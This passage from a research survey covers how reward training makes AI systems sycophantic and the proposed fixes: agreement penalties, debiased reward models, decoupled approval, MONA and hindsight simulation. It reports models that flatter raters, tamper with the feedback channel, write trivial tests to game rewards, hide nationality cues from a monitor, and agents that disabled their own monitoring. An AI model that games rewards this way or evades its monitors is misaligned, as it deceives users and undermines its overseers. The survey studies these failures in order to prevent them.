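The correction applies only to prompts that reveal a false belief. The maximum with 0 means nothing is subtracted if corrections already do at least as well as agreement. In the example, λ = log(7.39/2.72) = 1. Agreeing answers now score 1, the same as corrections, and agreement stays at 50 percent. A penalty of 2 would reduce agreement to 27 percent but also move the model further from the RLHF result than the condition requires.

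Unlike a predictor of the whole rating, the agreement penalty lowers the reward for every agreeing answer to a prompt by the same amount, so a clear correction still outscores a muddled one. But λ measures the gap between two groups of answers, whatever causes it. If agreeing answers also tend to be warmer, the penalty also removes their reward for warmth.

Computing a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not work on new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single shared λ, which holds average agreement steady but lets agreement on individual prompts change. Suppose the agreeing answer leads by 2 points on one prompt and has no lead on another, and both start at 50 percent agreement. With β = 1 and a shared λ of 1, agreement rises to 73 percent on the first and falls to 27 percent on the second. The average is still 50 percent, but the model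 agrees with the more tempting misconception more often than before.

### Raters and the people they agree with

Optimization amplifies a bias toward agreement that is already in the reward. When the reward is learned from human feedback, Shapira and colleagues trace this bias to comparisons between an answer that agrees with a user's mistake and one that corrects it. Across these pairs, they average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the difference in mean reward between the agreeing and correcting answers. If the choices do not fit, a positive average still implies that the reward favors agreement, provided the average is large compared with the reward model's errors.

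Agreement can win most comparisons even when the learned reward is higher for correction on average, so counting wins is not enough to predict the bias. Suppose raters prefer agreement to a correction 60 percent of the time for nine-tenths of agreeing answers, but only 1 percent of the time for the worst tenth. Agreement then wins 54 percent of all comparisons. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the larger group and −4.6 for the worst tenth, which average to about −0.09, so the learned reward is slightly higher for correction on average.

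Raters may favor agreement because it feels supportive, even if they know the user is wrong, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Based on the second explanation, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophantic rewards and models when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Someone who thinks muscle turns into fat will probably prefer the answer that confirms it, but an independent rater may know it is false.

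They did not test this, but it matters because thumbs-up ratings in a chat product, like those used to train OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, come from the people who wrote the prompts. A direct test would have prompt writers and strangers rate the same pairs of answers.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides half of that comparison. A language model wrote 100 opinionated questions, such as whether modern art is just lazy, along with a flattering and a plainer answer to each. Human raters, who had not written the questions, chose the flattering answer only about half the time. This fits the conjecture, but the study had no raters judging answers to their own opinions.

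Replacing people with AI judges may not help. Shapira and colleagues suggest that their analysis supports using feedback from written rules or models, which might avoid human raters' biases. But the AI judges Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time.

### How often the reward favors agreement

To measure the gap in real reward models, Shapira and colleagues used questions from SycophancyEval, the test set from Anthropic's 2023 study of sycophancy. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others challenged the assistant's earlier one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to correct any mistake. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

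Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer and similar for all three reward models. Although corrections scored higher on average on most prompts, sycophancy can still increase overall if the score gaps on the remaining prompts are large enough or the starting model is less certain on them.

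The researchers next checked whether these gaps predict behavior. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N means stronger optimization. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward had favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

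The prediction could have failed, because the answers used to measure the gap came from different models than the answers in the selection test. But the same reward model scored both sets, so the result is only weak evidence of how a different reward model would behave. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the instruction to support the user may have produced a more encouraging style, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Not every prompt contained a clear mistake, either. In one, the user asks the assistant's favorite color and suggests blue.

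### Trying a penalty

Shapira and colleagues derived their correction but did not train a model with it. They credit an earlier experiment, described in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), with showing that a penalty of this general kind can work. Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognize sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity. They used about 400 labeled examples, and the best probe correctly classified 94 percent of those held back for testing. The corrected reward is R − λS, where S is the probe's score.

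They set λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the original reward among answers about the same poem, rather than calculating it from m₁ and m₀. S also differs from A in being negative for answers that look independent, so those answers receive a bonus.

For the test, the language model OpenChat-3.5 commented on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. Papadatos and Freedman measured how often each claim made the comments more positive than comments written with no claim, then subtracted the rate for "dislike" from the rate for "like". For example, another model, Starling-LM, was more positive about 70 percent of the poems the user claimed to like and 7 percent of those the user claimed to dislike, a gap of 63 points.

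On 300 poems, using an ordinary reward model, UltraRM, to choose the best of up to 32 comments widened the gap. Choosing with the penalty included narrowed it. A second reward model, Starling-RM, narrowed the gap without a penalty and narrowed it further with one. So not every reward model favors flattery, and a fixed penalty may sometimes correct for a bias the reward model doesn't have.

This test does not closely match the theory. A low opinion of a poem is not a false belief, and part of the probe's training data was comments on other poems. Papadatos and Freedman also selected among finished answers instead of training a model, and they left the question of how much the penalty harms other qualities for later work. Shapira and colleagues consider that question more important, since a trainer with a reliable detector can always reduce agreement by penalizing it heavily.

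Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, used an agreement penalty in reinforcement learning. They gave a model a question with evidence for one answer or for its opposite. The model replied once without social pressure and again after a user had claimed authority and asserted an opinion. The evidence was the same both times, so a change in the reply could be attributed to the pressure. This resembles the comparison with a null action, though the researchers do not draw that parallel. For this purpose, the reply without pressure is a better baseline than silence because it isolates the influence of the user's claim from the rest of the answer.

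Their reward has five parts. Four favor staying close to the unpressured reply, following the evidence, adopting the opposite position when the evidence supports it, and getting factual questions right. The fifth subtracts points for hedging and for agreeing with the user's opinion. A separate language model calculates most of this by judging whether one text supports or contradicts another.

Llama-3.1 scored 0.287 for hedging and agreement when trained without the penalty, compared with 0 when trained with it, while its other scores barely changed. Before this training, it had scored 0 on factual questions and 0.07 on matters of opinion. The other four parts of the reward therefore encouraged hedging or agreement that was mostly absent at the start, and the penalty cancelled this side effect.

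The training also helped with a kind of pressure it had not included, in which users suggest a wrong answer. All five models tested on SycophancyEval became 16 or 17 percentage points less sycophantic, though Llama-3.1 still gave in 55 percent of the time, down from 71.5 percent. On another benchmark, two types of sycophancy, emotional validation and indirectness, fell by 11 to 18 points, but the models accepted a user's framing or moral position as readily as before. Those cases require a model to question the user's assumptions, not just withstand a claim of authority. Because its reward did not come from human ratings, the experiment also does not test the correction by Shapira and colleagues.

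### Reward models that ignore flattery

A penalty adjusts the reward model's score without changing the model itself. Other researchers try to train a reward model so that flattery does not affect its scores.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, aim for a reward model whose score would stay the same if only the flattery in an answer changed, a property called counterfactual invariance. Pairs of answers that differ only in flattery are hard to obtain, so the researchers use a weaker condition that any such model would have to meet. During training, they penalize differences between the distribution of scores for answers with flattery and the distribution for answers without it.

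A stricter version makes this comparison separately among the answers that raters chose and among those they rejected. If flattery appears in 80 percent of good answers and 20 percent of bad ones, for example, flattering answers are better on average. Forcing flattering and unflattering answers to have the same scores would then remove some of the reward for quality. Making the comparison separately for good and bad answers avoids this.

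Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, train a small classifier alongside the reward model. The classifier uses the reward model's internal representations of two answers to predict which one contains the cue. They train the reward model to represent the answers in a way that makes this prediction harder, while still predicting which answer people prefer. This reduces the mutual information between the cue and the representations, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other.

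Both methods need someone to name the cue in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. They split the reward model's representation of an answer into two parts and calculate the score from only one of them. They train a second predictor to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training removes from that part whatever lets the predictor succeed. That part should then contain only features irrelevant to quality.

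All three groups added a stock phrase to training answers, more often to the preferred ones, and then checked how much the reward model relied on it.

| Study | Phrase | What the researchers measured | Ordinary reward model | Debiased reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | "Yes, you are right." | Prompts on which all 50 answers contained the phrase after training | 92.7% | 62.6%, or 19.8% with the stricter version |
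| Li and colleagues | "Yes, you are right." | Accuracy when the worse answer began with the phrase | 79.7% | 86.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | "Sure, here is the response:" | Accuracy lost by training on the altered data | 11.4 points | 1.7 points |

The figures from Li and colleagues come from their most heavily altered dataset, in which 80 percent of the pairs contained the phrase. When only 20 percent contained it, an older method that compresses the whole representation was slightly more accurate than theirs, at 86.6 percent against 85.1 percent. They also made datasets in which the phrase appeared mostly in rejected answers. On these, the ordinary reward model learned to score answers with the phrase lower. It was more accurate when the worse answer contained the phrase than when neither did, at 90.7 percent against 82.3 percent in one case.

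These tests show that a reward model can learn to ignore a phrase, which is easier than learning to ignore flattery. The phrase that Yang and colleagues used does not flatter anyone. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the user always suggested the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" was true. Real flattery can take any wording, and it may be part of the argument rather than a prefix.

The method of Yang and colleagues also has a problem in principle. Training strips the part that the score ignores of anything that predicts people's preferences. If raters like flattery, then flattery predicts their preferences, so that step does not keep it out of the score. The method also compresses the part that the score uses, which may be why it disregarded the phrase. Ratings alone cannot separate flattery from quality, so someone has to name the cue or provide pairs in which only the flattery differs.

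Bharadwaj and colleagues took the second approach. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five faults, including flattery, length and vagueness, then trained a reward model on pairs in which the exaggerated version counted as worse. The reward model kept its general accuracy on a standard benchmark, and its preferences differed from the human majority's in 32.5 percent of cases, averaged over the five faults, a modest improvement from 39.4 percent. Matching human preferences is also a limited goal for flattery. The raters in this study were about as likely to choose a flattering answer as a plain one, so a reward model that matched them perfectly would neither reward nor penalize flattery.

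Removing a cue can also remove useful information. Wang and colleagues tested their stricter version on movie reviews in which positive opinions had been tied to a topic such as music or comedy. This version reduced reliance on the topic, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic fell from about 74 to 58 percent. Accuracy rose on restaurant and shoe reviews.

### What a fixed correction misses

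An agreement penalty depends on a detector, and training still rewards any agreement the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often imply a belief without stating it, and that neutrality is hard to distinguish from soft endorsement. Suppose a correction earns 1 point, open agreement 2, and a subtle endorsement 1.9. If the detector takes 1 point off open agreement but misses the subtle kind, subtle endorsement earns the most.

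| Answer | Starting share | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the user | 50% | 46.6% | 29.5% |
| Agrees openly | 45% | 41.9% | 26.6% |
| Agrees subtly | 5% | 11.5% | 43.9% |

At β = 3, total agreement has risen from 50 to about 70 percent, but the agreement measured by the detector has fallen from 45 to 27 percent. A developer who relied on the detector would conclude that the penalty was working.

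The trainer also needs to know which of the user's beliefs are false. Papadatos and Freedman found that a probe trained only on matters of opinion classified all agreement as sycophantic, so a penalty based on it would punish a model for confirming that the earth is round. They added questions with known answers and labeled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. But a trainer who knows the right answer could reward correctness directly, as Wen and colleagues did. The penalty has an advantage if the trainer wants to keep what the model learns about tone and clarity from human ratings, or if a probe trained on questions with known answers also works when the trainer doesn't know the answer. Errors in the labels would carry over into the probe.

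Even a perfect detector would only return agreement to its starting level. If the starting model endorses a false belief 90 percent of the time, the penalty allows it to keep doing so. The penalty also doesn't address high ratings earned by means other than agreement, such as made-up statistics.

Finally, λ is correct only for a particular starting model, reward model and optimization pressure, whereas the fish's negative image keeps adapting. A developer who replaces the reward model or collects ratings from different people has to measure m₁ and m₀ again. Updating λ frequently would track such changes better, but it would require a steady supply of new answers with reliable labels. If those labels came from judges the system was already flattering, the estimate would drift with the bias it was meant to remove.

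## Collecting feedback that the action cannot reach

A trainer can avoid estimating the self-induced part of approval by collecting feedback that the judged action could not influence. In the car repair example, the driver could rate the mechanic's plan before he starts work, or wait a month to see whether the car still runs. Researchers have tried both timings with AI systems, and have also had the judge rate an action other than the one the system took.

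### Rating one action while taking another

Decoupled approval, the method of Uesato and colleagues, separates the action that a system carries out from the action that a judge rates. It builds on a model of tampering from Kumar and colleagues, in which the system never sees the judge's feedback directly. At each step, the system carries out one action and submits a query, which here is a possible action for the judge to rate. The judge's true rating then passes through a world that the system can affect, and the system observes the result:

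observed rating = true rating + corruption

If an action overwrote every rating with the same number, the ratings would carry no information and no method could learn from them. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that corruption changes each rating by adding an amount that depends on what the system did but not on the query. A button that adds 10 to every rating fits this assumption.

They also assume that the judge's approval accounts for an action's long-term consequences. The system can then choose the most approved action at each step without planning for later ratings, which makes the training myopic.

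In ordinary training, the judge rates the action the system just carried out. If the system pressed the button, it receives only the raised score. It could instead describe every action to a person and wait for a rating before acting, but that person would have to keep up with every step. Decoupled approval achieves a similar effect without the wait. The system draws two actions independently from its current policy, the probabilities with which it chooses actions. It carries out one, submits the other as the query, and learns only from the rating of the query.

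### Why the added points drop out

Suppose "work" deserves 1 point and "press the button" deserves 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to any score recorded at that step. In ordinary training, work earns 1 and pressing the button earns 10, so training favors pressing the button.

Now suppose the system uses decoupled approval and chooses each action half the time. Pressing the button raises half of the ratings for each action. Work gets 1 or 11, for an average of 6, and the button gets 0 or 10, for an average of 5, so work keeps its true lead of 1 point.

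One version of the method uses a policy gradient, which adjusts the policy after each rating:

change in policy = learning rate × observed rating × ∇log π(query)

Here π(query) is the probability of choosing the queried action, and ∇log π(query) is the direction that makes that action more likely. If a single number controls the policy and both actions are equally likely, ∇log π(query) is +0.5 for work and −0.5 for the button.

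| Action carried out | Query | Observed rating | Push toward work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | +0.5 |
| Work | Button | 0 | 0 |
| Button | Work | 11 | +5.5 |
| Button | Button | 10 | −5 |

These four cases are equally likely, and the average push is +0.25, the same as if the button added nothing. Ordinary training includes only the cases where the query matches the action carried out. Their average is −2.25, which pushes the system toward the button.

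The general proof takes one line:

average push = E[true rating × ∇log π(query)] + E[corruption] × E[∇log π(query)]

The system drew its two actions independently, so the last term equals the average corruption times the average of ∇log π(query). The second average is always zero, because probabilities add up to 1 and any increase in one is offset by decreases in the others. The last term is therefore zero, however large the corruption is.

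However, the corruption cancels only on average. A single push in the table can be as large as 5.5, so the system may need many ratings to find an average of 0.25. The electric fish, which Uesato and colleagues do not discuss, relies on the opposite condition. Its negative image cancels interference because the pulse is locked to the command, while decoupled approval turns the corruption into noise by breaking its link to the rated action.

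### A correlation that builds up during training

Drawing the two actions independently is not always enough. Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, in which a system keeps a running estimate of each action's value and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the system presses the button 90 percent of the time in the first half of training and 10 percent in the second, and its queries follow the same proportions.

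| Ratings | Average for work | Average for the button |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 10 | 9 |
| Second half | 2 | 1 |
| Both halves pooled | 2.8 | 8.2 |

Work is rated 1 point higher than the button in each half, but the button is rated far higher when the halves are pooled. Most queries about the button came from the first half, when the system often pressed it, which inflated every score. The two actions were independent at any given moment, but both depended on a policy that changed over time.

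The solution is to weight each rating in inverse proportion to the probability of its query. Both halves then count equally for each action, and the averages return to 6 and 5. Uesato and colleagues ran the two-action example 100 times from random starting estimates. With this correction, the system preferred work on more than 80 percent of steps in 98 of the runs. It did so in 15 runs without the correction and in none with ordinary approval. A developer who pooled ratings from several versions of a model could have the same problem.

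### The apple-collecting experiment

Uesato and colleagues then tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw like any other object. In the main task, small apples were worth 1 point each, and a large apple worth 10 lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

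| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent trained on true rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent tampering rate probably reflects accidental contact. The agent trained with decoupled approval had the same rate. The pattern was similar but weaker with Q-learning, where agents tampered in 26 percent of episodes under ordinary approval and 12 percent under decoupled approval. Penalizing detected tampering did not solve the problem, because the agent eventually learned to avoid detection.

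Ordinary approval, without decoupling, produced most of the improvement. It was already myopic, so the agent had no reason to look for the blocks and tampered only when it came across them while collecting apples. Decoupling also removed the reward for tampering in those cases. In a second task, where the approval signal itself discouraged tampering, every approval-trained agent tampered in 1 to 3 percent of episodes, and decoupling did not lower the rate.

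The judge in these experiments was a neural network that had learned the task from true rewards, so its approval was far more reliable than a person's. The agents also trained for about 100 million steps, which would be impractical if people had to supply the ratings.

In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah points out that the judge does not need to recognize tampering, as long as it goes unrewarded. If an assistant proposes rewriting the file that holds its ratings, the judge need only see that this does not help the user. But Shah also notes that each episode in the experiment began with the blocks back in place. The method stops training from reinforcing tampering after the agent has tried it, which would be too late if a single act could permanently corrupt the ratings.

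### Flattery travels with the query

The proof fails if the corruption depends on the query. Suppose the system chooses between working and giving a compliment, which deserves 0 points but makes the judge add 10 when rating it. A query about work then earns 1 and a query about the compliment earns 10, whichever action the system carried out. Training therefore favors the compliment, just as ordinary training favored the button.

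Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if it raises the observed feedback specifically for queries about itself. They acknowledge that such actions violate their assumption, which they consider too strong for many real settings. They suspect the method may still work if the system rarely chooses these actions, but they leave the question open.

In a conversational system, it is hard to collect feedback that the action cannot influence. A judge can rate a description of an action such as "press the button" without anyone pressing it, and the description does not alter the score. But a judge normally has to read an answer to rate it, and a compliment in that answer can flatter the judge even if the answer is submitted only for rating. The trainer could show the judge a neutral summary instead, but someone would have to write the summary accurately.

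Decoupling can cancel some influence on people. An early example in the paper is an assistant that gradually makes its user more inclined to give high ratings. If the user becomes equally generous toward every query, the added points cancel. Kumar and colleagues describe an assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games. The user will then probably rate game suggestions higher than others, so the added points depend on the query and do not cancel. Decoupled approval therefore protects against tampering with the rating channel better than against sycophancy.

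### Answers that nobody reads

A system cannot use an answer to flatter someone who never sees it. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke used this fact in their 2017 proposal for counterfactual oracles, which are question-answering systems trained only on feedback about answers that no human supervisor sees. Uesato and colleagues describe these systems as a related form of decoupling.

Suppose a city asks such a system how many people will visit its museum next Saturday. In randomly chosen weeks, the answer stays hidden, and a computer later scores it against the ticket count. In the other weeks, officials read and use the answer, but the system receives no score, so it gains nothing from a forecast that makes itself come true, for example by prompting officials to advertise.

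This arrangement needs a result that someone can measure without reading the answer. Ticket sales are such a result, but an explanation of muscle loss has none, because its value lies in what the reader learns from it. Much of what people ask an AI assistant for is valuable in the same way.

### Approval before the consequences

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, keeps the judge's attention on the action the system took but changes when the judge rates it. The judge predicts how useful a step will be and approves or disapproves before seeing the results. Training on each step then uses only that step's reward:

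ordinary training: reward for step 1 + reward for step 2 + …

MONA: reward for step 1 + the judge's forecast of how much step 1 will help

The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early step earns little by itself but makes a later reward easier to get. *MONA* tested this by having a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem.

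Suppose a set of thorough tests and a set of trivial ones are both correct, and each earns 1 point. The program then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 1.6 with thorough tests and 2 with trivial ones, so it reinforces writing trivial tests. MONA uses only the first step's reward to train that step, and that reward is 1 either way. This removes the incentive to write trivial tests but doesn't create one to write thorough tests.

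In the experiment, ordinary training and MONA used the same ratings. Ordinary training led the model to write one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, the test used a list already in order, so a program that returned the list unchanged could pass. The MONA model scored lower during training but did better on thorough tests that the researchers had kept back.

In a second experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its own summary. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With 1 point for a match and −1 for a mismatch, a model that relied on cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model given ordinary training exceeded this limit by learning to describe the same finances more favorably for some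 nationalities. The monitor that looked for references to nationality did not detect this. The MONA model stayed near 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

MONA cannot prevent flattery within a single answer. A programming model could also cheat in one step by writing code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. The trainer has to choose steps small enough for the judge to evaluate.

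### When outcomes return to the rating

MONA's protection weakens as the judge's approval depends more on outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers rated each summary by giving it to a frozen copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision. Myopic training could not reward the model for coordinating with its own later decisions, but the model still learned to influence the frozen copy through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again.

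*MONA* therefore arranges kinds of approval on a scale. At the safest end, the judge rates a step by whether it would help the judge finish the task personally. This also restricts the system most, because the system gets no credit for a plan that only it could complete. A less restrictive judge predicts how useful the step will be if the system continues, as in the main experiments. At the other end, the judge watches the whole task and calculates approval from the final reward, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

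Better-informed judges do not necessarily make the method safer. In one of the paper's examples, the overseer uses a prediction market to rate loan summaries. Traders might notice the hidden signs of nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why traders predicted a high reward.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) later examined the judge's quality in the original MONA paper's third test environment, Camera Dropbox. An agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Heath analyzed the original researchers' released data, in which agents with ordinary training exploited the camera 91.5 percent of the time. MONA agents with perfect approval never did, and they completed the task as intended 99.9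 percent of the time.

Heath then replaced the perfect approval with classifiers trained on examples of intended and unintended behavior. The best agent never exploited the camera, but it did the task properly only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent with so little skill at pushing boxes has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show that MONA is safe with an imperfect judge. As Heath acknowledges, the approval signal may have been too weak to teach the agent anything.

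### Rating after simulated outcomes

A judge who rates advice as soon as it is given has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice can distort that guess. *RLHS* therefore shows the judge a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. In its main setting, a shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the shopper has to ask about them.

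Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a shopper that a television has 8K resolution. The shopper buys it and gives the chatbot five stars. Another chatbot truthfully tells a second shopper that no available model has 8K, and that shopper buys nothing and gives it three stars. Training on these ratings would reward the lie. With hindsight simulation, the first shopper rates the chatbot after learning that the television lacks 8K, and might give it one star.

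The simulator must not rely on the chatbot's claims about what the television can do. The researchers point out that a trainer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The chatbot can still influence what the shopper buys, but not what the purchase turns out to be. The effect resembles that of a path-specific objective, although the paper does not make that comparison.

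The researchers trained small Llama models on comparisons made by the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which played the shopper and simulated the outcomes. They measured how well each purchase served the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

With immediate feedback, one version of the 7-billion-parameter model received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its shoppers' average purchase score was −0.71. With hindsight feedback, its rating was 0.41 and the purchase score was 0.18. The purchase score was still positive, at 0.12, when the small model itself was the simulator, so the simulation did not have to be especially accurate.

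A study with 200 people gave similar results. Participants shopped with help from a chatbot trained in one of the two ways, then rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and all participants rated the chatbot again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
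| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely distinguished the two chatbots, although one served shoppers much better. This is strong evidence that the timing of ratings matters when a user will soon discover whether a claim was true. But the participants only evaluated the finished chatbots, so the study does not test training on hindsight ratings from real people.

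Hindsight helped less with sycophancy. On a benchmark that measures how much answers change with the user's stated preferences, the original model scored 0.685, where lower is better. Training on immediate feedback raised the score to 0.700, and training with hindsight lowered it to 0.667. Both kinds of training covered only shopping, so the small improvement outside that setting is encouraging.

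The method also works only if the outcome reveals the mistake. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no new information, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase could escape a bad rating. Similarly, the booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to discourage trips when the booking tool failed. Some mistakes, such as praising a mediocre poem, may never have an outcome that reveals them.

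### What each arrangement closes and costs

None of these papers uses the four routes to self-induced approval, so the table applies them to the methods.

| Arrangement | Route it closes | What it asks of the judge | Cost to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | Altering the recorded signal, if this adds equally to every rating | Rating actions that nobody carried out | Small in the apple experiment, but learning is noisier |
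| Counterfactual oracle | All four for the answers it scores, if an answer can affect the world only through its readers | A result that is measurable without reading the answer | Most open-ended help falls outside it |
| MONA | Changing the judge or altering the record, when the benefit comes in a later step | Predicting the value of each step | The system cannot learn strategies whose value the judge fails to foresee |
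| Hindsight simulation | Hiding or misreporting facts that the outcome exposes | Reading the outcome as well as the conversation | None apparent in the shopping tests |

Only the counterfactual oracle stops a system from saying what the judge wants to hear, and it does so by excluding the conversations in which flattery occurs.

The demands on the judge may be the largest obstacle to decoupled approval and MONA. Uesato and colleagues note that decoupling makes rating harder, because the judge has to imagine what would have followed from an action the system did not take. They suggest asking about larger decisions, such as where a robot should go, instead of each motor command. People could rate larger decisions more naturally, but a single large decision may give the system more opportunity to tamper.

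*MONA* illustrates the loss of capability with a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Move 37 of the second game looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and judges who rated it in advance would have discouraged it. Training with MONA can still produce better results than copying an expert. *MONA* proves that if approval correctly measures how well the expert would do after each step, the trained system will do at least as well as the expert.

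Because of this drawback, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and instead advised developers to monitor those systems more closely. In 2026, OpenAI's agents disabled some of their own monitoring, which weakens the case for relying on monitoring alone. But MONA might not have prevented those incidents, since nobody has shown that the agents acted to gain a later reward.

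### Forecast or hindsight

MONA and hindsight simulation conflict, because MONA keeps outcomes away from the judge and hindsight simulation shows them to the judge before the rating. *MONA* argues that the hindsight feedback in *RLHS* could bring back multi-step reward hacking, as in the experiment with the frozen loan decision-maker. It recommends using forecasts for future superhuman systems and addressing flattery within a single step with other methods, such as giving judges better assistance.

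The simulated shopper in the shopping experiment reads what the chatbot wrote and acts on it, just as the frozen decision-maker in the loan experiment acted on the summary. Hindsight simulation stops the chatbot's claims from changing the outcome of a given decision, but not from influencing the decision itself. This does little harm in the shopping experiment because the outcome is a good measure of success, and a chatbot that steers people toward suitable, inexpensive televisions is doing its job. In the loan experiment, the score rewarded the use of nationality, so steering the decision toward a higher score made the result worse. Hindsight is therefore most useful when trainers trust the measure of success but not people's forecasts, while forecasts are safer when trainers distrust the measure itself.

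### The dispute over myopic training

Researchers disagree about the value of myopic training, which Richard Ngo questioned in a 2020 critique that *MONA* cites. Critics raise the practical objection that the judge has to predict an action's consequences. Suppose an agent emails a potential customer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the trainer can wait for the reply and reward the result, and the algorithm assigns some of the credit to the email. With myopic training, the judge has to decide right away whether the email was a good idea. For a complicated task, this could mean forecasting the effects of thousands of steps.

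Defenders reply that somebody has to make such forecasts, because trainers cannot wait decades to learn whether a decision was wise. They would rather leave the forecasts to the judge than to a system whose goals they do not yet trust. Some suggest that the judge could rate each step after the task is finished. Critics object that this restores the original problem, because if a series of steps misleads the judge about the final result, the judge will approve of each one. The frozen decision-maker in the loan experiment supports this objection, since myopic training failed there once the ratings depended on outcomes.

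Defenders of myopic training argue mainly that mistakes in approval are less dangerous than mistakes in a reward. In a well-known case, a boat-racing program earned points by circling through the same targets instead of finishing the race. A person asked to approve each maneuver would probably have rejected the circling. Critics answer that a person handing out the points would have rejected it too, so human judgment, not myopic training, would have prevented the problem. They add that judges can evaluate an unfamiliar strategy only by predicting its outcome, which makes their approval vulnerable to many of the same errors as a reward.

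Both sides accept that a system trained one step at a time may still plan ahead. A language model, for example, learns to predict one word at a time but writes coherent paragraphs. *MONA* claims only to remove an incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise create, and concedes that a model might pursue a longer scheme for other reasons.

The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the judge or the system is more capable. If the judge, perhaps with help from other AI models, understands the task better than the system does, step-by-step approval can guide the system with little loss of performance. If the system is more capable, the judge will reject good steps that look strange and may approve bad ones that look sensible. Heath's experiment shows how much performance can suffer with a weak judge, but its runs were too short to show whether the cheating would return.

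## Checking the discount: records, self-reports and clean references

A trainer who subtracts a predicted bias from the ratings, or moves the rating out of the system's reach, still has to check whether this worked. Ratings alone cannot show that, because they could rise when the work improves or when the judges become easier to please.

Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, illustrates this problem with a small game. A player chooses between two buttons, only one of which pays a point, and a scorekeeper reports each result. After four rounds the reports reverse. Either the buttons have swapped values, or the scorekeeper has started reporting the opposite of every result. Further play cannot show which explanation is true, because both predict the same reports in every later round. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2017 and recommended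 giving the learner richer data about the feedback channel. In the game, one independently verified result is enough. If round 5 paid no point and the scorekeeper reported no point, the scorekeeper is honest and the buttons have swapped.

To check a discount on approval, a trainer needs a trustworthy record of what the system did and some clean feedback, meaning ratings the system could not have influenced. The system, a separate monitor or the judge could supply either one. The table is a rough guide, and none of the studies below uses this division.

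| Holder | Keeping the record | Giving clean feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Has access to its own outputs and internal states, but may misreport them | A copy of the system tends to favor its own work |
| A separate monitor | Can store a log out of the system's reach | Has no vanity to flatter, but may share the system's blind spots |
| The judge | Sees only what reaches the judge, and may not notice an altered rating | Can do so if the judge is informed and the system has had no chance to persuade |

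### Mistaking one's own output for evidence

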